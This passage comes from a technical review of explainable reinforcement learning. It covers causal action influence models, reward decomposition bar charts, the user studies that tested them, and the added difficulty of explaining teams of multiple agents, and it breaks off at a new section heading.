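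Participants may have predicted the agent better because they learned about the agent or because they learned how StarCraft works. They rated their own experience with the game at 2 out of 5 on average, and they learned from the answers that depots and barracks allow more units and that units destroy the enemy. Anyone who learns this can better predict a sensible player, even without learning anything about this particular agent. An agent with an odd habit would have been a harder and more informative test.

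### What an action makes possible later

For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the same four researchers asked 30 people to explain the StarCraft agent's behaviour in their own words and collected 240 explanations. These most often mentioned actions and features of the game, followed by time, particularly what the agent would do later. One participant wrote that the AI wants barracks so that it can then train soldiers. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm makes it possible for ice to form the next day, and the ice causes an accident.

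A distal explanation also names the later action that the current one most clearly enables. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, learns to identify that later action from the agent's past steps. If a user asks why the agent trains a soldier instead of building barracks, the causal answer is that it does so to have more units and destroy more of the enemy. The distal answer adds that the agent has too few units for now and that training more makes an attack possible.

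The second change is a decision tree that imitates the policy and replaces the structural equations. To keep the tree readable, the researchers give it no more leaves than the agent has actions. In the StarCraft example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot, and the user again asks why it didn't build barracks. The tree chooses a depot when there are more than two barracks and at most five attack units. The system lowers the number of barracks to 1.99, just below the tree's threshold, and the tree now chooses barracks. The answer contrasts 3 barracks with 1.99, which isn't a possible number of buildings but makes it clear enough that the agent already has plenty.

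The tree predicted the agents' actions better than the equations in all six domains:

| Domain | Equations, best of three methods | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Two-legged walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The system still uses the causal graph to delete every condition in the tree that is not on the action's causal chain. This filter is meant to remove irrelevant variables, but it can also remove a real reason for the action. If the warehouse robot does respond to the warning lamp, a tree that imitates the robot may well include the lamp. The filter would then delete the lamp from the answer, because the lamp is not on any chain from driving to delivering a part.

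In a study with 90 people, each participant saw three scenarios built in StarCraft II, one with no explanations, one with causal answers and one with distal answers. When the agent fought an enemy, people correctly predicted 60% of its actions with distal answers, about half with causal answers and 38% with no explanations. When it rescued a missing unit, they predicted 80%, 71% and 62%. In both scenarios, distal answers were significantly better than no explanations, but not significantly better than causal answers. In the third scenario, the participant and the agent built something together, and the difference was large, at 81% with distal answers and 50% with causal ones. But that scenario asked participants "What would you do next?" instead of what the agent would do. An answer that names the next action directly helps with that question, so the result is better evidence that distal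 answers help people work with an agent than that they help people understand it.

The causal answers did less well than in the first study. They did better than giving no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and only on one of the two statistical tests.

### Letting the computer find the graph

The researchers drew all the graphs for both studies by hand and acknowledge that this may not be feasible in larger domains. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) uses an algorithm to find the arrows. The algorithm draws an arrow from a variable in the present state, or from the action, to a variable in the next state if knowing the first still helps to predict the second once all the other possible causes are known. A neural network then learns the equations, along with weights that show how much each cause matters under a given action. Dropping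 the causes with small weights turns the general model into an action influence model for that action.

To explain a decision, the system simulates the next few steps and highlights every path from the present state to a reward. In a StarCraft exercise where the agent earns a point for each soldier it produces, the paths showed two uses for a supply depot, based on rules nobody had given the system. The agent needs a depot before it can build barracks, and the number of depots limits how many soldiers it can have.

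Yu and colleagues also built an environment with misleading correlations, where they knew the true causes. Their method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for using the network's weights without the independence tests. In the StarCraft exercise, using the weights alone led to conclusions like "supply depots multiply by themselves over time".

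An algorithm can only find causal links that show up in the agent's experience. In StarCraft, more workers bring in more money, but the graph had no arrow from workers to money because the agent had rarely tried building more workers. In a moon-landing task, the algorithm found no causes for the lander coming to rest. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that coming to rest is not important in the agent's policy. It could equally mean that the data were too uniform for the algorithm to find the causes.

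Someone also has to choose the variables. The StarCraft interface provides hundreds, too many for the algorithm, so the researchers reduced them to six. The choice matters because causal claims depend on which variables are in the model. For example, a graph without barracks would show depots as a direct cause of soldiers.

### Newer ways to find causes

Deliberate experiments can reveal causes that tests on passive data miss. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) add a small random disturbance to every action of a trained agent and record how its total reward changes. From many such runs they learn a model with two variables, a cause Z and the total reward Y. Z is a weighted summary of the states and actions over the whole run. Training adjusts the summary until disturbing the small model has nearly the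 same effect as disturbing the real system. The weights show which behaviour, at which moments, raises or lowers the reward.

The method showed that an agent that swings a pendulum upright did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. A diagram of how pendulums work would not have revealed this fault, because it lies in the agent's policy. For a simulated table tennis robot, the method identified swinging the arm forward too early as a cause of low rewards. It also indicated that balls towards the outer edge of the table were harder to return, which matched the positions of 400 balls the robot had missed. However, the method explains why an agent succeeds or fails overall, not why it took a particular action.

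*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) argues against tying arrows to actions in games with many units. An arrow from attack units to the enemy's base will always be there, because attacking is all that attack units do, so a spectator learns nothing from it. The paper's arrows instead connect strategic quantities, such as the numbers of each type of unit on both sides. For each pair, a statistical model estimates how one quantity affects the change in the other while the rest stay fixed, and an arrow remains if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. This took about half a second with 14 variables, compared with 21 seconds for a standard method based on independence tests. The estimates are sound only if no important variable is missing.

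The resulting models predicted 86% of actions in a small strategy game, compared with 80% for a decision tree, although the tree was better at pole balancing (94% against 91%). These figures leave out states in which the model found no cause for the action, so they may overstate its accuracy. In a study with eight experienced players of strategy games, all eight answers given with the causal model were correct, against four of eight without it. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, and it has too few answers to support a firm conclusion. One player saw two arrows showing that two types of unit each reduced the other, and thought this was a contradiction until the experimenter explained that the units compete for the same resources.

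Other recent evidence is less informative. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that explanations from a causal model learned alongside the policy varied 82% less than random explanations, but almost any non-random method should achieve that.

### A model of the world or of the policy?

The main objection to action influence models is that their equations describe how actions change the world, not how the policy chooses between them. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes explaining behaviour, or why an agent takes an action in a given situation, from explaining outcomes, or what its behaviour leads to. Action influence models answer questions about behaviour with facts about outcomes. Their inventors accept this objection in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, where they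 write that the equations show why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it.

The difference matters mainly when the agent plays badly, because what a well-trained agent does is usually a good idea. Suppose a flaw in training makes the StarCraft agent keep building supply depots long after it has more than it can use. If a user asks why, the system gives the same sensible answer as before, because the graph still has its arrows from depots to attack units to destroyed buildings, and this makes the mistake look like a good decision.

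Madumal and colleagues addressed this kind of worry in their first paper. They say the equations need only be "good enough" to explain particular decisions, and the test is whether the model can predict what the agent will do. If it can't, they say, it won't be useful to a person either. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it doesn't answer the objection. Their prediction rule assumes that the agent is following the best policy, so it is likely to fail in the cases where a user most needs an explanation. Good predictions also don't establish the reason for an action, as the example of the warehouse robot and its lamp shows.

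Imitating the policy with a decision tree brings the answer closer to what the agent does, but the same problem with the lamp remains. Yu and colleagues go further and train the agent on experience simulated by the causal model that later explains it. The agent's training and its explanations then depend on the same model, including the missing arrow from workers to money. But the policy is still a separate neural network, which does not use the graph to pick an action. Zhang and colleagues say that their graphs are a proxy for the agent's behaviour and are not meant to recover its internal reasoning.

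Anyone who can run the policy can directly check the system's claims about what the agent would have done. If the claim is that the agent would have built barracks with three supply depots instead of one, an engineer can give the policy the same state with three depots and see what it does. *STACHE* (2025) automates this kind of check for environments with discrete states. It searches the states around the present one, runs the policy in each, and reports where the action stays the same and the smallest changes that would alter it. Because it uses the policy itself rather than an approximation, its answers match the agent's behaviour exactly. It could show a user how many depots it takes before the agent switches to barracks, but it can't explain what the depots are for.

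## How can splitting the reward explain a choice?

An action influence model can make a mistake sound sensible, partly because it leaves out the Q-values that many agents use to choose actions. Reward decomposition uses those Q-values. The agent learns a separate Q-value for each named part of the reward, and the system answers "Why this and not that?" by showing the parts on which the chosen action does better than the alternative and those on which it does worse.

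### The delivery robot's numbers, part by part

The delivery robot's reward splits naturally into time (−1 for every move that doesn't reach the door), wet floor (another −8 on the wet square) and delivery (+20). For any move, the parts Rᵢ add up to the original reward:

R(s, a) = Σ Rᵢ(s, a)

Because a Q-value is itself a sum, we can add up each part over time and combine the parts afterwards, so it splits in the same way:

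Q(s, a) = Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

The robot's two options in the corner then look like this:

| Part | North | East | North minus east |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 13.1 | 16.2 | −3.1 |
| Time | −3.4 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Wet floor | 0 | −8.0 | +8.0 |
| Total | 9.7 | 6.3 | +3.4 |

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) calls the last column a reward difference explanation and draws it as a bar chart. The person waiting at the door can now learn that the robot went north because avoiding the wet floor was worth more than the delay.

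In the delivery row, the northern route has the lower value only because the robot delivers two moves later. The robot is certain to reach the door on either route, but someone who sees the shorter bar might think it could fail to deliver. A split by type of reward doesn't show when the agent expects each reward, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) points out. That paper splits the Q-value by time instead. The method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) similarly predicts what will happen at each future step after a given action, even one the agent would not choose.

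### Why all the parts need the same policy

To learn the parts, the agent receives a list of rewards after each move instead of a single number. In the method of Juozapaitis and colleagues, it then shifts its estimate for each part a little towards

Rᵢ + γ × Qᵢ(s′, a⁺)

Here a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q-value in the new state. Every part uses the same a⁺, even if another action would be better for that part alone. The rule comes from an earlier algorithm for cooperating agents, with reward parts in place of the agents. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that if the agent stores its estimates in a table and tries every action in every state often enough, the total settles at the best policy's Q-value and each part settles at its correct share. Their version for neural networks follows the same rule, but the proof doesn't cover it.

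An older method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), lets each part of the reward use its own best action. It was designed to speed up learning, not to explain choices. It can go wrong if, for example, the delivery robot can also wait in its corner for a reward of −1. The best move for the delivery and time parts is east, with values of 16.2 and −1.9. The best move for the wet-floor part is north, with a value of 0. These values add up to 14.3, which no route earns, because the robot can't take the short way and stay dry. HRA would then value waiting at −1 + 0.9 × 14.3, or about 11.9. That is more than the 9.7 for going north, so the robot waits. On the next move it faces the same comparison and waits again.

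Another method, SARSA, updates every part using the action the agent actually takes next. The parts then add up correctly because they all describe the same policy, but that is the policy the agent followed during training, including its random moves. On the upper row, a random move can take the delivery robot down onto the wet square. SARSA would therefore give going north a negative value for wet floor, although the trained robot never steps there once the random moves stop.

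### The shortest sufficient answer

Some agents' rewards have too many parts for a bar chart to help much. An agent for the game Dota 2, for example, learned from more than ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only the advantages needed to justify the choice and the disadvantages needed to show why it takes that many advantages.

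Suppose a hospital robot has five reward parts and takes a long corridor instead of a short one. The differences in favour of the long corridor are:

| Part | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wet floor | +6 |
| Crowding | +5 |
| Noise | +1 |
| Delivery | −7 |
| Battery | −1 |

The system first adds up the disadvantages, which gives d = 7 + 1 = 8. It then finds the smallest set of advantages whose sum is greater than d. No single advantage is enough, but wet floor and crowding together give 11, so these two form the positive half of the explanation. If several sets of the same size exceed d, the system picks the one with the largest sum. It can therefore find the set by adding advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds d.

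For the negative half, the system subtracts the smallest selected advantage from the sum of them all, which gives v = 11 − 5 = 6. This is the total without the weakest advantage. It then finds the smallest set of disadvantages whose sum is greater than v. The delivery penalty of 7 is enough by itself, so the explanation leaves out the battery. Neither advantage alone would have outweighed this penalty. The answer is that the robot took the long corridor because it was drier and less crowded, although the delivery would be worth less.

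For the small delivery robot, the same procedure keeps the wet floor as the only advantage and delivery as the only disadvantage. In other cases it removes nothing, because every part is needed to justify the choice. The paper also states that both halves of the explanation are empty when an action is better on every part. However, its definition would still select the largest advantage, because an empty set of advantages sums to zero, which is not greater than the total disadvantage of zero. Naming that advantage is probably more useful to a user than an empty answer.

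### Faults that a total hides

Juozapaitis and colleagues tried the method on two simulated tasks, mainly to see whether it would help engineers. In a grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure, the agent trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure chest and kept walking into a wall until time ran out. Its separate Q-values showed why. Taking the treasure would end the game, but after walking into the wall the agent could still collect either reward. The gold Q-value for that move included the gold, and the treasure Q-value included the treasure, so the total counted both even though the agent went after neither.

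In the moon-landing task, agents trained with the shared rule or with SARSA landed safely. But their explanations showed that almost every decision depended on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, such as rewards for slowing down and getting closer to the pad. The penalty for crashing hardly affected their decisions, even just above the ground. An engineer would want to know this, because an agent that relies mostly on shaping rewards may behave badly where those rewards don't match the real goal.

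The researchers also noticed large positive Q-values for parts that can only be penalties. They traced these to the program that adjusts the network's weights, which had let small positive errors appear early in training and grow. This kind of error is obvious in a single part, since a penalty can't be positive, but it would be very hard to spot in the total.

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues also use split values to find out why training goes wrong. They extend the technique to actor-critic agents, in which one network chooses the actions and another estimates how good they are. The bars for such an agent show the second network's estimates. These estimates affect the agent's choices through training, but the agent doesn't add them up when it acts.

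### What 124 non-experts learned from the bars

Unlike engineers, most users do not know what a Q-value is. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course on AI. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which a tank has to attack one of four objects on each map. The agent gained points for damaging or destroying enemies and lost points for harm to its own side. Its reward had six parts, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three types of object: enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

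The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group saw only the game, and the others also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. Saliency maps highlight the parts of the input that most affect the network's output. Before each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions for four basic ideas, such as that the agent tries to maximise its score, with small bonuses and deductions for details.

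| Comparison of description scores | F | p |
|---|---|---|
| Bars and maps together against no explanation | 8.37 | 0.005 |
| Everyone who saw bars against everyone who did not | 6.45 | 0.012 |
| Everyone who saw maps against everyone who did not | 3.00 | 0.086 |

Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none. Bars might still help on their own. Each group had only about 30 people, and there was a significant difference between everyone who saw bars and everyone who didn't. But half of the people who saw bars also saw maps, so that difference doesn't show how well bars work alone.

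Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent expected heavy losses from damage to its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. Yet it seemed to attack friendly objects only when it had no alternative. One participant wrote that the AI seemed afraid of being given a map with nothing but friendly forts. The researchers called this paranoia and traced it to SARSA. During training the agent had sometimes attacked friendly objects at random, and its estimates still included the losses from those attacks.

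The bars accurately showed the numbers the agent added up to choose its targets, but those numbers were wrong as forecasts of what would happen. A user needs to know whether a bar is meant to show how the agent chose or what will happen. Eight people without any training in AI found a real fault in the agent's estimates, which is impressive, though they were only about one in eight of those who saw the bars.

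The results were less favourable when people predicted the agent's next move. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. At another, everyone who had only bars predicted wrongly. Bars seemed to help most when an enemy tank was on the map. Most people were surprised that the agent ignored tanks if it had another enemy to attack, but none of the six reward parts was for tanks. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the study, concludes that it is unclear whether bars help people predict actions.

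The bars also took effort to read. With four possible actions and six reward parts, the screen showed 24 bars. Among participants who got explanations, those who saw bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007). The group that saw both bars and maps ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. A minimal sufficient explanation might have reduced this load, but the study didn't test one.

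### Choosing which moments to show

Reward bars explain one decision at a time, so someone has to choose which decisions to show the user. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combines the bars with a policy summary, a short overview of what an agent typically does. An algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS selected the states for the summary, picking those where the choice of action matters most. In a driving simulation, it measured how much the choice matters by the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values in a state. In the game Pacman, where some actions are redundant, it used the gap between the two highest.

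The researchers trained several agents with different priorities, such as a driver that put speed first and another that favored the right-hand lane. Participants then judged which reward part in each pair the agent gave higher priority. Some saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw states drawn at random from the agent's runs, with or without bars in both cases.

Bars significantly improved participants' answers in both the driving study (127 people) and the Pacman study (159 people). The choice of states made a significant difference only in Pacman, and only without bars. Adding the summary to the bars did not significantly improve answers overall, but it may have helped when the choice was close. For a driver that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of answers were right with both, 44% with bars and random states, 26% with the summary alone and 18% with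 neither. The groups were too small to be sure that the summary contributed to the difference between 55% and 44%.

Participants had to say which part of the reward an agent valued more, which is exactly what the bars show. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well. Another problem in Pacman is that participants with bars saw some of the same evidence that the researchers had used to write the answer key. The size of a reward doesn't determine an agent's priorities in Pacman, because ordinary pills are worth little but are everywhere, so the researchers worked out the correct answers by watching each agent's actions and Q-values.

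The agents were also trained with HRA. Splitting the reward did not visibly harm the driving agent's performance, and the inventors of HRA had reported good results in Pacman. But an agent can play well even when its bars show rewards that it will never collect together. The bars in these studies are therefore good evidence of what the agents added up when choosing, but less reliable as forecasts of the rewards they would collect.

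### Showing the action not taken

A bar for "speed" shows that the agent expects to gain from going fast, but not what would happen on the road. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a method that shows the outcome of an alternative action as a video. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action once, lets the usual policy continue for seven more steps, and plays the result alongside what the agent did. In the driving simulation, a red rectangle marks where the car would have been.

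The researchers tested the videos with 115 people who each saw one kind of explanation, and again with 49 people who saw all three kinds. Participants again had to judge which reward parts mattered most to an agent.

| Explanation | Correct, 115 people | Correct, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

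The combination of videos and bars was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies, but it isn't clear that the videos caused the improvement over bars alone. People who saw only bars saw them for the chosen action, while the combined display had bars for both actions. Being able to compare the two actions might account for much of the gain. In the smaller study, participants also saw the combination last, after they had practised with the other explanations.

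Although people scored well with the combination, 53% of the 49 who tried every explanation ranked it last, and 57% ranked the videos first. Ratings of confidence and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between explanations in either study.

A single changed action often makes little difference, because the agent can correct it on the next move. When Amitai and colleagues picked states by the gap between Q-values, the car tended to return to its original path and the two videos looked almost the same. They instead picked states in which the two paths ended in situations of very different value. This makes the videos informative, but the paths may not differ much at the particular moment a user asks about. The videos also show the agent's second-best action, which may not be the alternative the user had in mind. The algorithm could accept an alternative from the user, but the researchers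 leave this for later work.

### From rewards to features of the state

The bars show that the wet floor mattered to the delivery robot, but not how the robot recognised it. If a reflection in the camera image looks like water to the robot, the bar for wet floor will be just as long. One remedy is to define the parts of the reward by things that people can see. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, did this for a robot arm that had to pick up cubes in a set order of colours. They split the reward into one part for the right colour and one for the right shape. Each action was a whole grasp at a point in the image rather than a small movement, which could be the start of a reach for any of several objects.

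In one scene the arm chose a blue cube over a red one. The blue cube had values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, and the red cube had 0.017 and 0.745. The blue cube was chosen because its advantage of 0.54 for colour outweighed its disadvantage of 0.23 for shape. But both objects were cubes, so shape alone can't explain why their shape values differed so much. The gap may come from errors in the estimates or from how easy each cube was to grasp, and the bars don't show which.

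The system puts such numbers into sentence templates or passes them to a language model that answers questions. In the paper's example, the list of differences given to the language model contains a sign error. The chosen cube scored 0.09 higher on shape than another blue cube, but the list gives −0.09. Since the chosen cube also scored slightly lower on colour, the list implies that the agent should have chosen the other cube. Errors like this can make the language model's answers wrong.

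Naming parts after visible properties doesn't work for every task. Causal state distillation, which Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, developed, instead learns which features of the state each part depends on. For each part, a neural network produces a mask that hides some of the state and lets the rest through. Training pushes the masks towards three properties:

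- Sufficiency: what a mask lets through is enough to predict its part of the reward.
- Sparsity: the mask lets through as little as possible.
- Orthogonality: the masks for different parts have as little information in common as possible.

Training also teaches the system to ignore features that the designer knows are irrelevant, such as the displayed score in a video game. In Gopher, a farmer protects carrots by hitting a gopher and filling its holes. An ordinary saliency map of the Q-value for filling holes highlighted the scoreboard, even though the change in score is an effect of filling a hole, not a cause. The learned masks highlighted the farmer and the gopher instead.

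To check the masks, the researchers gave the agent only the unmasked features and counted how often it still chose the same action. It did so 84.6% of the time in Gopher and 65.8% in Pacman. Without the sparsity and orthogonality requirements, the Pacman figure rose to 88.2%, but those masks let through about 93% of the state, so they explained very little. Pacman is harder because its rewards depend on each other. Eating an energy pill earns its own reward and also makes the ghosts edible, so the same feature matters to two parts of the reward.

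The masks behind these figures learn to predict the immediate reward, so they can show which features earn the agent points now, but a choice often depends on rewards many steps away. A second version of the method ties the masks to the Q-values and makes the agent act on the masked state alone, so that features outside the masks can't influence it. This brings the explanation closer to the decision, but it lowered the average score in Pacman from 27.9 to 19.8, and the masks again tended to include irrelevant objects. In a simple grid world where the researchers knew the true causes, this version was more accurate than the first.

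### Someone has to name the parts

Reward decomposition works only if the reward splits into parts people understand. Game rewards usually do, because players score points for different things. Lu and colleagues noted in their work on the robot arm that most robotic tasks base the reward only on success or failure, so it has no parts to separate.

Even when the reward can be split, leaving out a part can distort the explanation. The driving agents in the studies of policy summaries and COViz lost 3 points for a crash, but the explanations had bars only for speed, changing lanes and driving on the right. If an agent changed lanes to avoid a collision, no bar could show that reason, and a participant would probably have concluded that it did so for the lane-changing reward. Splitting the reward too finely causes the opposite problem, too many bars, as the 24 in the strategy game showed.

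An engineer normally has to split the reward into parts before training starts. It is also possible to learn a value for each part once the policy is finished, by updating each value according to the action that policy would take. The bars would then show how much of each part the policy is expected to earn, but the policy would not have used those values to decide.

Software can do some of the naming. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives a language model the reward function's code and a short description of the system, and asks for a version that returns each part separately with a name. This saves work when the code already adds up recognisable terms, but a plausible name may still be wrong. Causal state distillation can learn a split from the total reward alone. The learned parts have no names, so in Gopher the researchers had to inspect the results to find out which part was the reward for hitting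 the gopher.

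## Why do these answers not carry over to several agents?

The methods described so far focus on one agent and treat everything else as its environment. In a warehouse or on a road, several learning agents may act at once, and each changes the situation the others face. A correct answer about one agent can therefore miss the reason for what happened.

### One policy or several

The joint state is the states of all agents at one moment, taken together, and the joint action is everything they do at that moment. A centralised policy sees the joint state and chooses the joint action. With decentralised policies, each agent has its own policy and acts only on what it observes. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describes three arrangements:

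- Trained and run centrally: one policy controls all the agents. Any single-agent learning method will work, but the agents need fast and reliable communication.
- Trained centrally and run separately: during training, the algorithm can use information that no single agent has. Afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. This is the most common arrangement.
- Trained and run separately: each agent learns by itself. This is the only option when there is no simulator or other way to train the agents together.

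Explanation depends most on whether the agents run under one centralised policy or separate decentralised ones. A user can question a centralised policy as a single decision-maker, but with decentralised policies, no single policy chose what the team did. Boggess's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divides the subject into these two cases.

### A rescue team with 262,144 combinations

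*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) gives an example with one aerial robot and two ground robots on a small grid. Rescuing a victim requires the aerial robot and either ground robot, while removing an obstacle requires both ground robots. Any robot can fight the fire, which is behind a wall and the obstacle. A robot can detect a task only from a neighbouring square.

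Each robot is described by six predicates, which cover whether it has detected and whether it has completed each of the three tasks. Three robots therefore give 18 yes-or-no variables and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. A fourth robot would raise the number to almost 17 million. The number of possible "and" conditions, which limits exact minimisation, grows even faster, from 729 for one robot to about 387 million for three. If each robot can wait, move, rescue, fight the fire or remove the obstacle, three robots have 5³ = 125 joint actions.

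The trained team reached only 63 of the 262,144 combinations, so storing them is easy. Many of the others are impossible, since no robot can complete the rescue alone, but some may just be rare. As with the warehouse robot's night-shift log, a minimiser can't distinguish the impossible combinations from the rare ones. With so few known rows and so many variables, it can also find short formulas that fit the log by accident.

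### The missing helper

Suppose a user asks, "When does the aerial robot rescue the victim?" The rescue requires a ground robot to act at the same moment. The simplest approach, applying Hayes and Shah's method to the aerial robot alone, can't express this requirement because it uses only that robot's predicates. It can give an answer like "when it detects the victim", which is wrong whenever no ground robot is there to help.

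Giving the method all 18 variables doesn't solve this. When Boggess and colleagues tried it, the answer was in effect that the aerial robot rescues the victim when it detects the victim, unless the first ground robot detects both the fire and the obstacle. That condition was enough to separate the recorded states, but the fire and the obstacle have nothing to do with the rescue, and the answer still doesn't mention a helper.

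A method based on abstract states therefore needs a way to choose which agents' predicates to use, and the choice depends on the task. Answering a question about the victim requires predicates of the aerial robot and both possible helpers, while answering one about the obstacle doesn't require the aerial robot's predicates. These roles aren't labeled in the log, so someone has to supply them or another method has to infer them.

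### Causes in another agent

Hayes and Shah present their method partly as a way for non-experts to diagnose faults. Suppose the robot that loads a belt puts a part in the wrong place, and the inspection robot then answers that it did not inspect the part because the part was out of reach. The answer is true, but it directs the user's attention to the inspection robot when the fault lies in the loading robot.

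An agent's behavior can also result from how the agents learned together. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever et al., 2017) describes two football players who learn from the number of goals their team scores. If one becomes a better scorer, the other's shots lead to worse results on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. An explanation of why this "lazy agent" never shoots would need to include its teammate's skill during training, which a user can't see from the current positions on the field.

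*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) lists changing conditions, large state spaces and partial observation among the reasons causes are hard to trace in multi-agent settings.

A causal model of a team has to include the actions of every agent that can affect the result. In an action influence model, each arrow belongs to an action of one agent. If the arrow from "victim found" to "victim rescued" belonged to the aerial robot's rescue action, the model would predict a successful rescue even when that robot acted alone, so the arrow should belong to a pair of actions. Giving each of the 125 joint actions its own equations would allow this, but each recorded step would train the equations for only one joint action, and many joint actions would have little or no data.

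Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, instead give every agent's action at every step its own variable, with an equation for the agent's policy. The model can then be used to trace an effect through the other agents' reactions. In one simulated case, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. Had the clinician overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success. About 46% of this effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54% from the change in the patient's condition. These two parts could not be separated in a model that lacked variables for the later actions.

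### No shared clock

When agents run separately, it may be impossible to reconstruct the order of events. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, consider agents that have no common clock and observe only their own contributions to a task. Suppose the rescue robots keep these logs:

| Robot | Completed tasks, in order |
|---|---|
| Aerial robot | victim, fire |
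| First ground robot | obstacle |
| Second ground robot | victim, obstacle |

We can tell that the rescue came first, because both robots that helped with it did something else afterwards. But the logs don't show whether the team removed the obstacle before or after fighting the fire. A person who knows that the obstacle blocks the way to the fire can guess the order. A system that has only the logs should say that the team "may" have removed the obstacle first. An explanation method designed for one agent doesn't have this problem, because a single agent's log is already in order.

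Partial observation also means that what an agent sees now may not be enough for it to act well, so Amato defines its policy as a rule that maps its whole history of observations and actions to its next action. The aerial robot, for example, might head back to a square because it saw the victim there three moves ago. Predicates that describe only the present would group this state with one in which the robot never saw a victim, although the robot acts differently in the two.

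The number of possible policies grows extremely fast as a result. A robot with two possible observations and two actions can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories over three steps, which allow 2⁷ = 128 policies. Three such robots have about 2 million combinations of policies over three steps and about 10²⁸ over five. An explanation system doesn't need to search all of these to describe the policies the robots learned. But a user who asks about an alternative plan is asking about other combinations, and the plan is only possible if each robot would have known enough to carry out its part.

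### One robot's share of the reward

The delivery robot's reward is split by meaning, into delivery, time and wet floor. A team's Q-value can also be split by agent. Sunehag and colleagues approximate it as a sum of one term per agent, each depending only on what that agent has observed. They designed this for training teams, and it suits that purpose because each agent can act on its own term after training. But the algorithm learns the terms only through their sum, and it does not require any term to be the Q-value of a particular reward.

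The terms are therefore hard to read as contributions. Suppose the aerial robot's term is 6 for rescuing and 1 for waiting, and a ground robot's term is 4 for helping and 0 for waiting. If we add 3 to both of the aerial robot's numbers and subtract 3 from both of the ground robot's, the total for every joint action and each robot's best choice stay the same. But when the aerial robot rescues and the ground robot helps, the aerial robot now appears to account for 9 of the 10 points instead of 6. The difference between two actions of the same robot doesn't change, so rescuing is still 5 points better than waiting. Bar charts are therefore safer for comparing one robot's options than for comparing robots.

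A sum also can't represent tasks in which agents depend on each other. Suppose the rescue is worth 10 if both robots act and nothing otherwise. The aerial robot's action then adds 10 only if the other robot also acts, but in a sum it has to add the same amount either way. QMIX, another training method, can represent this dependence because it only requires that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. The agents' values don't have to add up to the team's value, so they can't be read as shares of it.

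*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues, 2024) splits the value by agent and by named part of the reward. Its agents adjust how virtual-reality content is encoded for a wireless network, and the reward's parts include delay and the share of data packets that arrive. In simulations, packet delivery contributed most to good performance, which is useful to an engineer designing the reward. But if the rescue team used an additive split like this, value could still move between the bars for "victim rescued, aerial robot" and "victim rescued, ground robot" without changing the total, so the first bar wouldn't show how much of the rescue was due to the aerial robot.

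### Agents with opposed aims

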